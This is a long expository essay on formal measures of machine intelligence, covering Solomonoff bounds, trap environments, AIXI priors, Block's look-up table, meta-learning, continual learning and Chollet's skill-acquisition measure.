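*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the usual form of the bound. In each cycle, the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct next symbol falls short of 1 by some amount. Over all cycles, these shortfalls add up to at most K ln 2, or about 69 when K is 100 bits. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar bound for random sources, where the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to less than K ln 2 plus a constant.

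The bound limits the number of errors, but not when they happen. If a source prints a million zeros and then switches to ones, the predictor will make errors late in the sequence. A limit of 69 errors is also of little use for a sequence of 50 symbols. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore uses the result to justify applying the method to long sequences of low complexity. The bound is still a guarantee on the speed of learning, and it allows more errors only when there is more to learn.

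No comparable guarantee holds for agents that have to act. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers environments in which only one of N actions is correct, as with a combination lock that gives no partial feedback. Specifying one combination in a million takes about 20 bits. A predictor that repeatedly watches someone enter the combination will make at most about 20 poor predictions because of it. An agent that has to find the combination by trying may fail 999,999 times, or roughly 2^20. The agent can need so many more attempts because each failure rules out only one combination, whereas the predictor sees the right answer after every mistake.

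Clues can remove most of this search. If the combination is printed on the back of the lock, an agent that has read it has almost nothing left to search for. The search then grows as 2 to the power of the complexity that remains after the agent has made its observations, so it is short when little complexity remains.

### Traps

An agent can keep trying the lock, but the same work also describes an environment where the first action determines all later reward. The agent must choose between two doors with no clue to tell them apart. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the other to no reward, and the agent cannot go back.

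There are two such environments, one with the good door on the left and one with it on the right. An agent that goes left with probability p can expect to lose pT over T cycles if the good door is on the right, and (1 − p)T if it is on the left. The larger of these losses is at least T/2, so every agent has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments. An agent that tosses a coin has such regret in both. No agent can therefore be guaranteed low regret in all computable environments, since these include both. Greater intelligence would not help, because the agent gets no evidence about which door is good until it has made a choice it cannot reverse.

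One response is to count the choice of door as a single mistake, on the grounds that an agent with too little information to choose well deserves little blame. Sample complexity and asymptotic optimality both do this, since they compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Behind the bad door every policy earns nothing, so the agent there is acting optimally. Lattimore and Hutter concede that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately walked into such a state, and think the problem is unavoidable when mistakes can be permanent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that walking into traps is one way to achieve weak optimality, because the best policy inside a trap may be very simple.

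### Environments that forgive mistakes

The other response is to exclude traps. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still within reach after any finite series of actions. They prove that for any list of recoverable environments, some agent comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often in each of them. Its average may drop in between because recovery can be slow. If undoing k cycles of mistakes always takes another k cycles, each long experiment noticeably lowers the average.

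Ryabko and Hutter also require recovery to be fast for the average to settle at the best level. An agent that acts badly for k cycles and then learns the truth must be able to catch up with one that acted well throughout, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k. MDPs with finitely many states satisfy this condition if an agent can always get from any state to any other.

Leike and colleagues showed that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable and the discount meets some conditions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that without recoverability, regret may grow in proportion to time even for the policy that maximises discounted reward in a fully known environment. For example, an agent might have to choose once between a reward of 1 for 20 cycles followed by nothing, and a reward of 0.5 for ever. With γ = 0.95, the short burst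 is worth 0.64 and the steady reward 0.5, so the agent takes the burst. After 1,000 cycles it has lost 480 compared with the steady choice. The agent already knew the environment, so the whole loss comes from the discount.

The proofs rely on recoverability, but this is a strong assumption about the world. Hutter observes that losing an arm is irreversible. A child who learns about traffic by trial and error may be killed by the first mistake.

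### Exploring until destruction

Asymptotic optimality requires only that an agent do as well as it can from wherever it ends up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this is dangerous. They prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, it will eventually be either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

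The theorem depends on three conditions:

- The agent must be strongly optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. Merely doing well in the environment it happens to be in is not enough.
- The real environment must contain no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward from some point on. Occasional maximum rewards are allowed.
- An event counts as accessible only if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. Some fixed plan, carried out for a fixed number of cycles at such an opportunity, must have at least a fixed chance ε of bringing the event about.

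The proof can be illustrated with an agent that gives up a plan for good after trying it 50 times with poor results. One computable environment behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but gives maximum reward forever after the 51st try. The agent would never get this reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment. An optimal agent must therefore keep trying every plan forever, including plans that might destroy it. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000.

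Cohen and colleagues prove almost the same result for weakly optimal agents, except that the opportunities must make up a lasting share of all cycles. The asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Inq and Thompson sampling, try everything in this way even if the environment contains a heaven.

The definition of "incapacitated" is broad enough to include an agent that has built such good safety barriers that it can no longer destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues accept that an event may become inaccessible for odd reasons that involve no real loss of capacity, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world that could not reach destruction would usually be able to do very little. Like the guarantees it is used to criticise, the theorem sets no time limit. Exploration becomes rarer as the agent ages, so destruction could be very far off.

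The problem seems to come mostly from demanding success in every environment. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although he worried that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and keep jumping for as long as it could.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is not asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has a discount of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming. In the first cycle, trying the uncertain action once is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tries again in cycle 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the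 date will ever come is below 1 per cent. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so it never tries again. If the rewards start in cycle 200, it will lose half the available reward for ever and so fail by the eventual standard, although most people would call its decision sensible.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest goal. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. They prove that if Mentee's horizon is bounded, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Mentee relies on the mentor's knowledge instead of running dangerous experiments itself, so it is only as safe as the mentor.

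### Hibbard's defence of the eventual standard

A defender of the eventual standard can reply that most of these difficulties come from trying to cover every environment at once. Bill Hibbard's 2011 paper *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* proposes a measure that ranks environments by difficulty and scores an agent by how far up the ranking it can get. One of his objections to Legg and Hutter's measure is that it adds up rewards from the first step, whereas we allow people time to learn before we judge their intelligence.

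In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) wrote that an agent needs time to learn a new environment, which suggests scoring it later or even in the limit, but that speed of learning is also part of intelligence. He added that if the same weights on time apply to every environment, even the best agents will score almost nothing in very complex ones, because little weight will remain by the time they have learned enough.

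The 2011 measure uses a guessing game. In each round, the agent and its opponent, the evader, each produce a 0 or a 1. The agent wins if the two match; otherwise the evader wins. Both see all the earlier rounds. An agent masters an evader if it wins every round from some point onwards, however many it lost before then.

In the simpler version of the measure, agents and evaders are machines with a limited number of internal states. Class m contains all evaders with at most m states. An agent's intelligence is the largest m for which the agent masters every evader in class m.

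This design avoids several weaknesses of the eventual standard. Neither a memorised sequence of answers nor luck can beat a whole class of evaders. The game also has no traps. An early mistake may change what the evader does later, but an agent that understood the evader could still win every remaining round.

Agents remain unequal even with unlimited time. An evader can run a copy of the agent and always produce the opposite of its guess. If the agent has s states, the evader needs at most 2s states, so the agent's score is below 2s even if the game never ends. Hibbard also proves that for any level there is an agent that reaches it. Legg and Hutter were right that long-run success at a single problem may show little, but eventually mastering a whole class of problems requires an agent with enough capacity.

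It is less clear whether that capacity is intelligence. The agent in Hibbard's proof lists all the evaders in a class, follows the first one that fits the record so far, and crosses off any that turn out wrong. There are about 10²⁶ ways to specify a machine with ten states, and the only limit the proof gives on the agent's mistakes is the length of the list. An agent that followed the majority of the remaining machines would cross off at least half of them with every mistake, so it would make at most 86 mistakes. Both agents master class 10, but the first is much like the blind searcher on the lock.

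Hibbard partly meets this objection by adding a second number. In the version with limited states, the full score is a pair (m, t), where t is the time after which the agent makes no more mistakes against any evader in class m. A higher m or a lower t means more intelligence. The score therefore reflects speed of learning, but t depends only on the last mistake. An agent that is wrong only once, in round 1,000,000, has a worse t than one that is wrong in each of the first 900,000 rounds, even though its regret is lower.

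Under this measure, a single failure can also keep an agent's score low. An agent that masters every evader with up to ten states except one with two states scores 1. Hibbard suggests one could relax the test by letting an agent pass if it wins some fixed share of the rounds.

The other version of the measure ranks evaders by how fast their computing time grows as the game goes on. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates the idea of measuring an agent by the growth rates of its defeated opponents' running times from Hibbard's particular way of measuring growth. It calls his way somewhat arbitrary and offers alternatives. Hibbard has to put the possible growth rates in some order, and suggests starting with a hundred constant limits and then a hundred that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the order started with a thousand constant limits instead, an agent that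 had scored 150 could score over 1,000 without playing any differently. His measure needs no discount rate, but its scale depends on the order chosen.

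## Whether a reward-based score can tell experience from intelligence

Discounted totals, bounded totals, regret and Hibbard's guessing game all score an agent only on its results. Suppose two people play the same game, and a friend has told one of them how to win. The informed player does better from the first round, but the rewards don't show why. If immediate success is a matter of experience, as Legg and Hutter hold, a measure of intelligence should give this player no extra credit for that early success.

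### An agent that is never behind

Changing the weights on early and late reward can't achieve this. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the rewards the informed player expects in each cycle, and y₁, y₂, y₃ the rewards the other player expects. With weights w₁, w₂, w₃ on the cycles, the informed player's lead is

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + w₃(x₃ − y₃) + …

If the informed player is not behind in any cycle and no weight is negative, then no term in this sum is negative. The informed player therefore scores at least as high under any temporal preference, including every geometric or quadratic discount. The long-run average gives the same ranking, and so does regret, since a player who knows the best policy has zero regret. There is no trade-off here like the one between the quick agent A and the thorough agent B, which were hard to rank because each did better in some cycles.

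A tester could give the first cycle's reward a negative weight by subtracting it from the last cycle's, much as Woodrow measured gains from practice. The informed player would then score zero because they would have nothing to gain. But a player who knew the answer and deliberately failed in the first cycle would get the highest score.

### Ten buttons

Testing agents in more than one environment works better. For example, a machine might have ten buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 each time an agent presses it, while the others give nothing. The same button gives the reward for all 100 cycles of the game.

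One agent always presses button 3. Another tries the buttons in random order until one gives a reward, then keeps pressing it. On average it presses 4.5 wrong buttons first, so it earns 95.5 out of 100, or 0.955 per cycle. A third does the same but always tries button 3 first. The table gives their average rewards per cycle.

| Agent | Button 3 always pays | All buttons equally likely to pay | Button 3 pays in half of games, the others share the rest equally |
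|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Searches in random order | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Tries 3 first, then searches | 1.00 | 0.955 | 0.975 |

If button 3 always gives the reward, an agent that can only press button 3 beats the random searcher under any temporal preference. If every button is equally likely to be the rewarded one, the searcher's expected reward rises from 0.1 in the first cycle to 0.2 in the second and eventually to 1, while the fixed agent's stays at 0.1. The searcher's expected reward is never lower than the fixed agent's, so it scores higher under every temporal preference.

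This works because the ten versions of the game look the same at the start. An agent has only the history to go on, so it must treat all ten alike in the first cycle, and its reward will average 0.1 whatever it does. No single answer learned beforehand would be right for every version. But if a screen showed the version number before the first press, an agent with ten stored answers would average 1.00. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sends the first signal, which can identify the environment in the same way. Variety therefore penalises stored answers only if the agent can't tell at once which answer applies.

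When button 3 is the rewarded button in half the games, the length of the game matters again. The fixed agent beats the random searcher in games shorter than nine cycles and loses in longer ones. In a game of 100 cycles, the agent that tries 3 first beats both. It leads the random searcher by an average of two rewards, although the two are equally good at searching. Its score would be the same whether it had played before, its designer had known the odds, or its first button had been picked at random. Experience now appears in the score as prior knowledge that fits the test. If button 3 were never the rewarded button, trying it first would lower the agent's score by an average of half a reward per game.

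Legg and Hutter object to giving machines human intelligence tests. A program made up of special algorithms for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. They propose testing machines on a much wider range of tasks.

A wide range of environments isn't enough by itself, however. Hibbard proved in 2008 that every agent gets the same score on one very varied set of environments. The set contains every machine that has a given number of internal states and never returns to an earlier one, all weighted equally. For every machine that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, another is identical except that it gives 0 there. The agent never sees that state again, so it can't use what it learned. Similarly, if someone moved the rewarded button in the ten-button game at random before every press, every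 agent would average 0.10, however clever it was.

Hibbard notes that the physical world never repeats exactly, but that people can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. A useful test therefore has to favour environments where the past helps predict the future. Once a tester chooses which regularities to favour, an agent can be better or worse prepared for them.

### AIXI and the choice of prior

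In the ten-button game, the best plan is to try the buttons in order of how likely they are to give a reward. AIXI does something similar with all computable environments. It scores highest because its initial expectations give those environments the same weights that Υ uses.

It seems fair to say that a preference for simple explanations is part of intelligence, and that AIXI didn't get it by looking at the test. But the reference computer determines what counts as simple, and AIXI has the advantage only if it uses the same reference computer as the tester.

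A tester can choose that computer to favour almost any environment. Hibbard describes one on which the program "1" produces an environment of the tester's choice, which gives that environment a weight of one half. All other working programs must begin with a long row of zeros. With twenty zeros, the other environments together have a weight of at most about one in a million. If the chosen environment is the game in which button 3 gives the reward, an agent that always presses 3 gets nearly the highest possible score, even though the measure still includes every computable environment.

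In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter give AIXI badly chosen initial expectations, which they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as always pressing button 3, and make AIXI start with a strong belief in an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but never gives reward again once AIXI departs from it.

AIXI's belief in the threat never weakens while it obeys the policy, because the threatening environment then looks the same as a harmless one. In a version with a threshold of 0.01, AIXI gives the threat a probability of about 99 per cent. It therefore expects less than 0.01 from departing from the policy, and obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If the policy is to press button 3, which gives a reward of 0.02, AIXI may press it for ever even though another button gives a reward of 1, like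 someone whose teacher said that the other nine buttons were deadly.

The same construction can make AIXI worse than chance. On a task of predicting a string of binary digits, it could follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, while random guessing gets half right. The one exception Leike and Hutter mention is an AIXI that cares only about the present cycle, which succeeds at prediction because no threat about the future can deter it. With this prior, a longer horizon can therefore make the agent perform worse.

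A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles and two possible actions. Each program for the reference computer begins with m extra bits, one per cycle, and each bit determines whether the computer swaps the two actions in its cycle. All combinations of bits are equally likely, so both actions have the same expected result and AIXI has no reason to prefer either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from acting at all.

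Leike and Hutter used the dogmatic prior to prove that any computable agent can score close to the maximum on some reference computer. They also prove two results about AIXI's own score:

- Whatever reference computer the tester uses, an AIXI built with a different one can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.
- Conversely, for any particular AIXI, a tester can choose a reference computer on which it scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1. An environment that punishes AIXI's first action for ever, and rewards every other first action for ever, is enough if it has nearly all the weight.

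Leike and Hutter regard these reference computers as unnatural, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. One suggestion is to require that a reference computer can imitate an ordinary one with a short program. With a threshold of 0.01, the computer behind the dogmatic prior needs at most seven extra bits to do this, so the rule would allow it. The computer behind the indifference prior needs up to m bits, so the rule would exclude it for long lifetimes.

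Solomonoff's predictor sees the right answer after each prediction, so changing the reference computer adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent gets no such correction for actions it never tries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also concludes that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and mentions extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy.

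Leike and Hutter also prove a counterpart to the argument about the informed player. In a single environment, one agent can be at least as good as another in every cycle, so the weights on time don't affect their ranking. Across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads them to that point, then gives one a reward of 1 forever and the other 0. The ranking of any two agents whose scores differ somewhere therefore depends on the weights of the environments. Anyone who claims that an agent did well through intelligence rather than favourable preparation has to defend those weights.

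### Practice before the test

Letting every agent train on sample environments before the test is one way to reduce the effect of preparation. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* credits this suggestion to Legg and Hutter. Legg and Veness state that very powerful agents such as AIXI would then score highly on any reference computer.

If button 3 is the rewarded button in half of the ten-button games, a good learner would notice after a few dozen practice games and begin to try 3 first. Its average would rise from 0.955 to 0.975, matching the agent that started with that habit. The agent that always presses 3 would stay at 0.50. Practice thus removes much of the advantage of prior knowledge, but only for agents that can learn from it.

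The dogmatic prior suggests an exception to Legg and Veness's claim. An AIXI that avoids new actions in the test may avoid them just as much in training, and would then learn little from it. The tester must also decide how long the training lasts. A short period favours agents that already know something about the test, and a very long one allows slow learners to catch up, so the score still depends on a choice of time scale.

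Legg and Hutter considered a test that runs through environment programs from shortest to longest. They said the tester would have to reset the agent's state so that it couldn't cheat by learning the order. An agent that works out the order has learned something, possibly quickly. This counts as cheating only because the tester wanted to measure learning within each environment, not across the series.

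Neither practice nor resetting shows how an agent got the knowledge it starts with. A tester needs information beyond the record of rewards to correct for that, which is why the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts separately for an agent's priors and its experience.

### Block's look-up table

The most extreme case of success through preparation is Block's giant look-up table. John McCarthy mentioned the idea in passing in 1956, and Block developed it into a full argument in 1981.

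In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block starts with the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He improves the test so that it doesn't depend on how easily the judge is fooled. In his version, a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to any series of remarks, including ones that nobody happens to make.

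Block then imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. After each remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the one so far and gives the next line. The list would be too long to make in practice. If a conversation had 100 remarks and each could be any of 1,000 sentences, the programmers would have to go through 10³⁰⁰ possible conversations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But the machine is logically possible, and Block says it would have no intelligence at all. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing behind it.

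His position doesn't require machines to think as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds work very differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

Block's machine bases its replies on the whole conversation, unlike the agent that always presses button 3. If someone mentions a sister called Ana, the machine can ask about Ana half an hour later. Someone could also turn the ten-button searcher into a table, provided it tries the buttons in a fixed order. For a game of 100 cycles, the table would need 955 rows, one for every history the searcher could meet. The table would press the same buttons as the searcher and earn the same rewards, so no score based only on rewards could distinguish them.

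Leike and Hutter prove that a table of this kind can nearly match even AIXI's score. If the table lists AIXI's actions for the first k cycles and any fixed action after that, it scores lower than AIXI by at most the discount weight after cycle k, which is about 0.006 for γ = 0.95 and k = 100. Such a table would need about 10³⁰ rows even if the environment could send only two different signals. The same method works for every discount whose weights have a finite sum.

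Legg and Hutter accept the consequence, since only success in a wide range of environments matters to them. They report that David Dowe would instead exclude the table by also requiring the agent to have a compressed representation of its subject.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection to Block, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. A tester could look for at least one difference in behaviour. A table that covers an hour of conversation contains no replies for the second hour, while a person can go on talking. A tester who sets a time limit loses the chance to observe this difference.

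Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligent". Block says he uses it to mean having thought or reason, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter want a scale of ability. One could consistently hold that the table has no thoughts and that it deserves a high score on their scale.

Legg and Hutter's reply is harder to reconcile with their own remark about experience, in which they give an agent less credit because of where its success came from. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises Block's objection as the concern that the machine's behaviour might be just memorised. This sounds very much like Legg and Hutter's complaint about experience.

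The two statements are consistent if the remark concerns evidence from one problem. Immediate success at one problem may come from a stored answer. When many environments start alike but need different actions, no single stored answer works in all of them, and an agent can score well only by responding to what happens. On this reading, the range of environments distinguishes intelligence from experience, a role the remark seemed to give to time. The statements conflict if "experience" means everything an agent brings to the test, because any of it that proves useful counts fully toward Υ. The first reading is more charitable and closer to the formula.

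### Learning in an agent that never changes

A further difficulty is that every agent in Legg and Hutter's framework is a fixed rule from histories to actions, so strictly speaking no agent ever changes. The ten-button searcher follows the same rule in cycle 100 as in cycle 1, but presses a different button because its history is different. In this framework, learning can only mean that an agent's actions depend on its history in a useful way.

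That differs from the usual picture of machine learning, in which a program learns by adjusting the numbers (weights) inside a neural network. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang, Legg and colleagues, 2019) explains how a network can learn after its weights have stopped changing. Meta-learning means training a system on many related tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. According to the paper, an agent trained in one maze learns only the way through that maze, but an agent trained in many different mazes learns a general strategy for exploring new ones.

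The simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias. In training, a program repeatedly picks a coin at random, clears the network's memory and has the network predict ten tosses one by one. It then adjusts the network's weights to improve the predictions. Each coin may have a different bias, so the network has to use the tosses it has seen rather than memorise one bias.

The ideal prediction, if all biases are equally likely, is

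probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

After three heads in a row, this gives a probability of 4/5 for another head. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences, a million tosses in all, and found that its memory had come to work much like a counter of heads and tails. In the ideal counter, heads followed by tails leads to the same state as tails followed by heads, because the order doesn't matter. The trained network can adapt to a new coin without further changes to its weights.

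*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on prediction tasks and slot-machine games. A Bayes-optimal agent does as well as possible on average, given how likely each task is. The trained agents behaved much like Bayes-optimal ones, and their computational structures were also similar, since one could approximately simulate the other. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes the same process as adaptation through activations alone, which are the temporary values a network computes as it reads its input. A language model with frozen parameters, like the one in Ng's example, may therefore still learn during a conversation.

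The coin network is a fast learner if we measure from the start of the test, and an experienced one if we measure from the start of training. It adapts to a new coin about as fast as is mathematically possible, but it needed a million tosses in training to become able to do this. Because its speed of learning comes from its experience, a measure that excluded the effects of experience would also have to ignore that speed. Similarly, people may learn a new card game quickly because they have learned many others.

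Experience also limits this speed. Ortega and colleagues warn that the network's accuracy in situations absent from its training, especially on sequences longer than the training sequences, depends on how well it generalises. They also give a more general form of the bound on Solomonoff's predictor, in which a poor prior adds at most log₂(1/P) bits to the total prediction loss, where P is the prior probability of the true source. For a prior of 1 in 1,000, that is at most about 10 bits.

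### When does an agent stop learning?

If learning is defined as dependence on history, a thermostat seems to learn, since its action depends on the temperature it has just measured. A stricter definition has to separate learning from merely reacting.

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) start from the same definition of an agent. They then choose a set of simpler agents, called a basis, and describe the original agent's learning as switching between members of this set. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves exactly like one member of the basis. It is a continual learner if switching between members can reproduce its behaviour but it never settles on one.

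For the ten-button game, a natural basis consists of ten agents that each always press a different button. The searcher switches between them until it finds the button that gives the reward. From then on it behaves exactly like one of them, so it is no longer learning. The agent that always presses 3 never learns, because it never switches.

Abel and colleagues call a problem continual if all the best agents in it are continual learners. The ten-button game becomes continual if the rewarded button changes about once every 1,000 cycles. An agent that starts searching again whenever its button fails loses about five cycles of reward each time, so it averages about 0.995 per cycle. An agent that keeps pressing the first button that worked averages about 0.10 in the long run.

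Abel and colleagues' own experiment has the same structure. An agent moved around a grid whose walls and rewards had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching between ten arrangements at every step. The agent kept an estimate of how good each action was in each place and adjusted it after every result. In one version the size of the adjustments stayed constant, and in the other it shrank to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept adjusting earned more reward on average. This is unsurprising, as they say, but it shows how an agent that has finished learning can earn less than one that is still learning.

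Earlier work focused on the environment. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) classify problems by what changes over time and what drives the change. Abel and colleagues define an environment as a function of the whole history, which already includes any such change, so they ask whether the best agents ever stop learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) adopts Abel and colleagues' definitions for agents that also take risk into account.

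Learning under this definition need not improve anything. An agent that presses buttons 1 to 10 in turn forever, whatever happens, counts as a continual learner because it never settles on one button, even though its reward averages 0.10. Abel and colleagues use reward only to judge which agents are best.

Whether an agent counts as learning also depends on which simpler agents are in the basis. If we add the searcher itself, it behaves like a member of the basis from the first cycle and so never counts as learning. The coin network is a less artificial example. If the basis contains every possible setting of the network's weights, the trained network has stopped learning, because its weights are fixed. But if the basis instead contains predictors that each give heads one constant probability, an ideal version of the network never stops learning, because its prediction shifts slightly after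 every toss.

Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has infinitely many bases that don't include it but can reproduce its behaviour. They defend defining learning relative to a basis because they suspect that any definition of learning needs some arbitrary point of reference. They also say that the choice of basis is tightly constrained in practice, because designers decide what kind of network to build, and memory and computing power limit its size.

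The second reply works well for people who build agents, since they know which parts stay fixed and which change. It helps less with comparing a person, a neural network and a table, which have no parts in common. A tester who sees only actions and rewards can choose any of the bases, and some of them reverse the ranking of the expert who has stopped learning and the beginner who is still learning.

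## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. Its formula includes this preparation, provided the tester knows what the system brought to the test.

Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by adding training data. He imagines a program that stores situations from a video game along with the right move for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data it could play any video game well, but it would still fail at anything very different from what it had stored.

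Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, probably using abilities that would also have helped with other tasks. Deep Blue won by search, without the general abilities researchers had once expected a chess machine to need, and what its makers learned was of little use outside similar board games.

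Chollet's argument resembles Legg and Hutter's remark about experience but goes further, because it also covers success after learning. He gives little credit to a program that needed a billion practice games, even if nobody told it anything about the game.

### The terms of the definition

Chollet distinguishes a learning system from the skill program it produces, which is a frozen version of its ability at one task. During training, the system receives situations from the task, responds, gets feedback and updates itself. After training, the tester tries only the skill program on new situations. For example, a method for training neural networks is a system, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. On this view, the finished network has skill but no intelligence, which is roughly the opposite of Ng's view of a frozen language model.

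The definition has five main terms:

- The scope is the set of tasks that count. The tester gives each task a value, ω. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give a high value to tasks that matter to people and none to the rest.
- Skill, θ, is the average score on new situations that the tester regards as good enough.
- Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Suppose the shortest program that reaches skill θ is 100 bits long. If someone who already has the untrained system needs only 80 more bits to specify that program, P is 0.2.
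- Experience, E, is the relevant information that training offers and the system doesn't yet have, added up over all steps and divided by the length of the solution.
- Generalisation difficulty, G, is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has the untrained system and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

Each task contributes ω × θ × G / (P + E), and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over the tasks in the scope. If the outcome of training depends on chance, each successful course of training counts in proportion to its probability, so a system that reaches θ only some of the time scores lower.

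Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short program fits both by answering "true" for any number above zero, but it gets the next point, −0.1, wrong, because the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

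This seems to conflict with Occam's razor, which Legg and Hutter use to set their weights. Chollet replies that preparing for an uncertain future requires information that the simplest account of the past leaves out. But if he had labeled the third point in his example "false", the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong.

### Equal skill from different amounts of experience

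To see how the terms combine, suppose two systems each start with 20 bits of the 100-bit solution (the numbers are invented). A course of ten lessons contains another 40 bits, 4 in each lesson, and the systems have to supply the last 40 by generalising. The quick learner absorbs all 4 bits of each lesson the first time. The slow learner absorbs only 1 bit each time it takes a lesson, so it has to take the whole course four times to reach the same skill.

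The slow learner meets 40 bits that are new to it in the first round, 30 in the second, 20 in the third and 10 in the fourth, which makes 100. With ω and θ set to 1, the scores are:

| System | Lessons | P | E | G | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | 40 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

The slow learner took four times as many lessons as the quick learner but scores half as high, not a quarter, because Chollet counts new information rather than lessons. If the quick learner also took the other thirty lessons, its score wouldn't change.

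A system that contains the whole solution from the start has a G of 0, so it scores 0 however skilled it is. Block's look-up table would therefore score 0 for conversation. But the tester now has to examine the system itself, because P and G depend on what it contains before training.

### Preparation before the test and delay during it

A discounted sum of reward can miss differences in learning speed that Chollet's formula includes. Suppose a quick learner and a slow learner act identically after finishing their lessons, and a tester starts counting reward only then. Their discounted rewards are equal under every discount, but Chollet's formula ranks the quick learner first because it includes the lessons.

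Suppose instead that a thousand empty cycles separate each lesson from the next. With γ = 0.99, even one gap cuts the weight of all later rewards by more than 99.99 per cent. Chollet's score stays the same, because empty cycles contain no information. The score also doesn't count the reward a system collects while training.

A discount penalises only delay during the test. Chollet's definition instead penalises the information a system receives, whether before or during the test, regardless of how long the system takes.

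The scores still depend on when the tester's record begins. If the tester treats both learners as new systems after their lessons, the 40 bits they have learned become priors. Each then has a P of 0.6 and an E of 0, and each scores 0.67. The slow learner's score doubles because its repeated lessons are no longer counted. Quadratic discounting had a similar problem, but the problem is smaller here because the knowledge a system has retained still lowers its score.

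### Can one unit measure both priors and experience?

In theory it can, since both are shares of the same solution, measured in bits, but nobody can compute them in practice. Finding P for driving a car, for example, would require knowing the shortest program that drives well. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar.

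Even with perfect measurements, adding priors (P) and experience (E) is a choice to count a bit that a designer built in as much as a bit the system learned through practice. Suppose one system has a P of 0.6 and an E of 0.1, another has a P of 0.1 and an E of 0.5, and they are otherwise equal. The second scores higher because its total is lower, at 0.6 rather than 0.7. If priors counted half, the first would score higher, with a total of 0.4 against 0.55. Someone who cares mainly about learning within a lifetime might well prefer this weighting.

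### Experts and low ceilings

If the formula is taken literally, studying can lower a person's measured intelligence. A student might score 0.67 in each of ten subjects and then study one of them until nothing in it is new. If the record starts at that point, the score in that subject falls to 0 and the average across all ten falls to 0.60.

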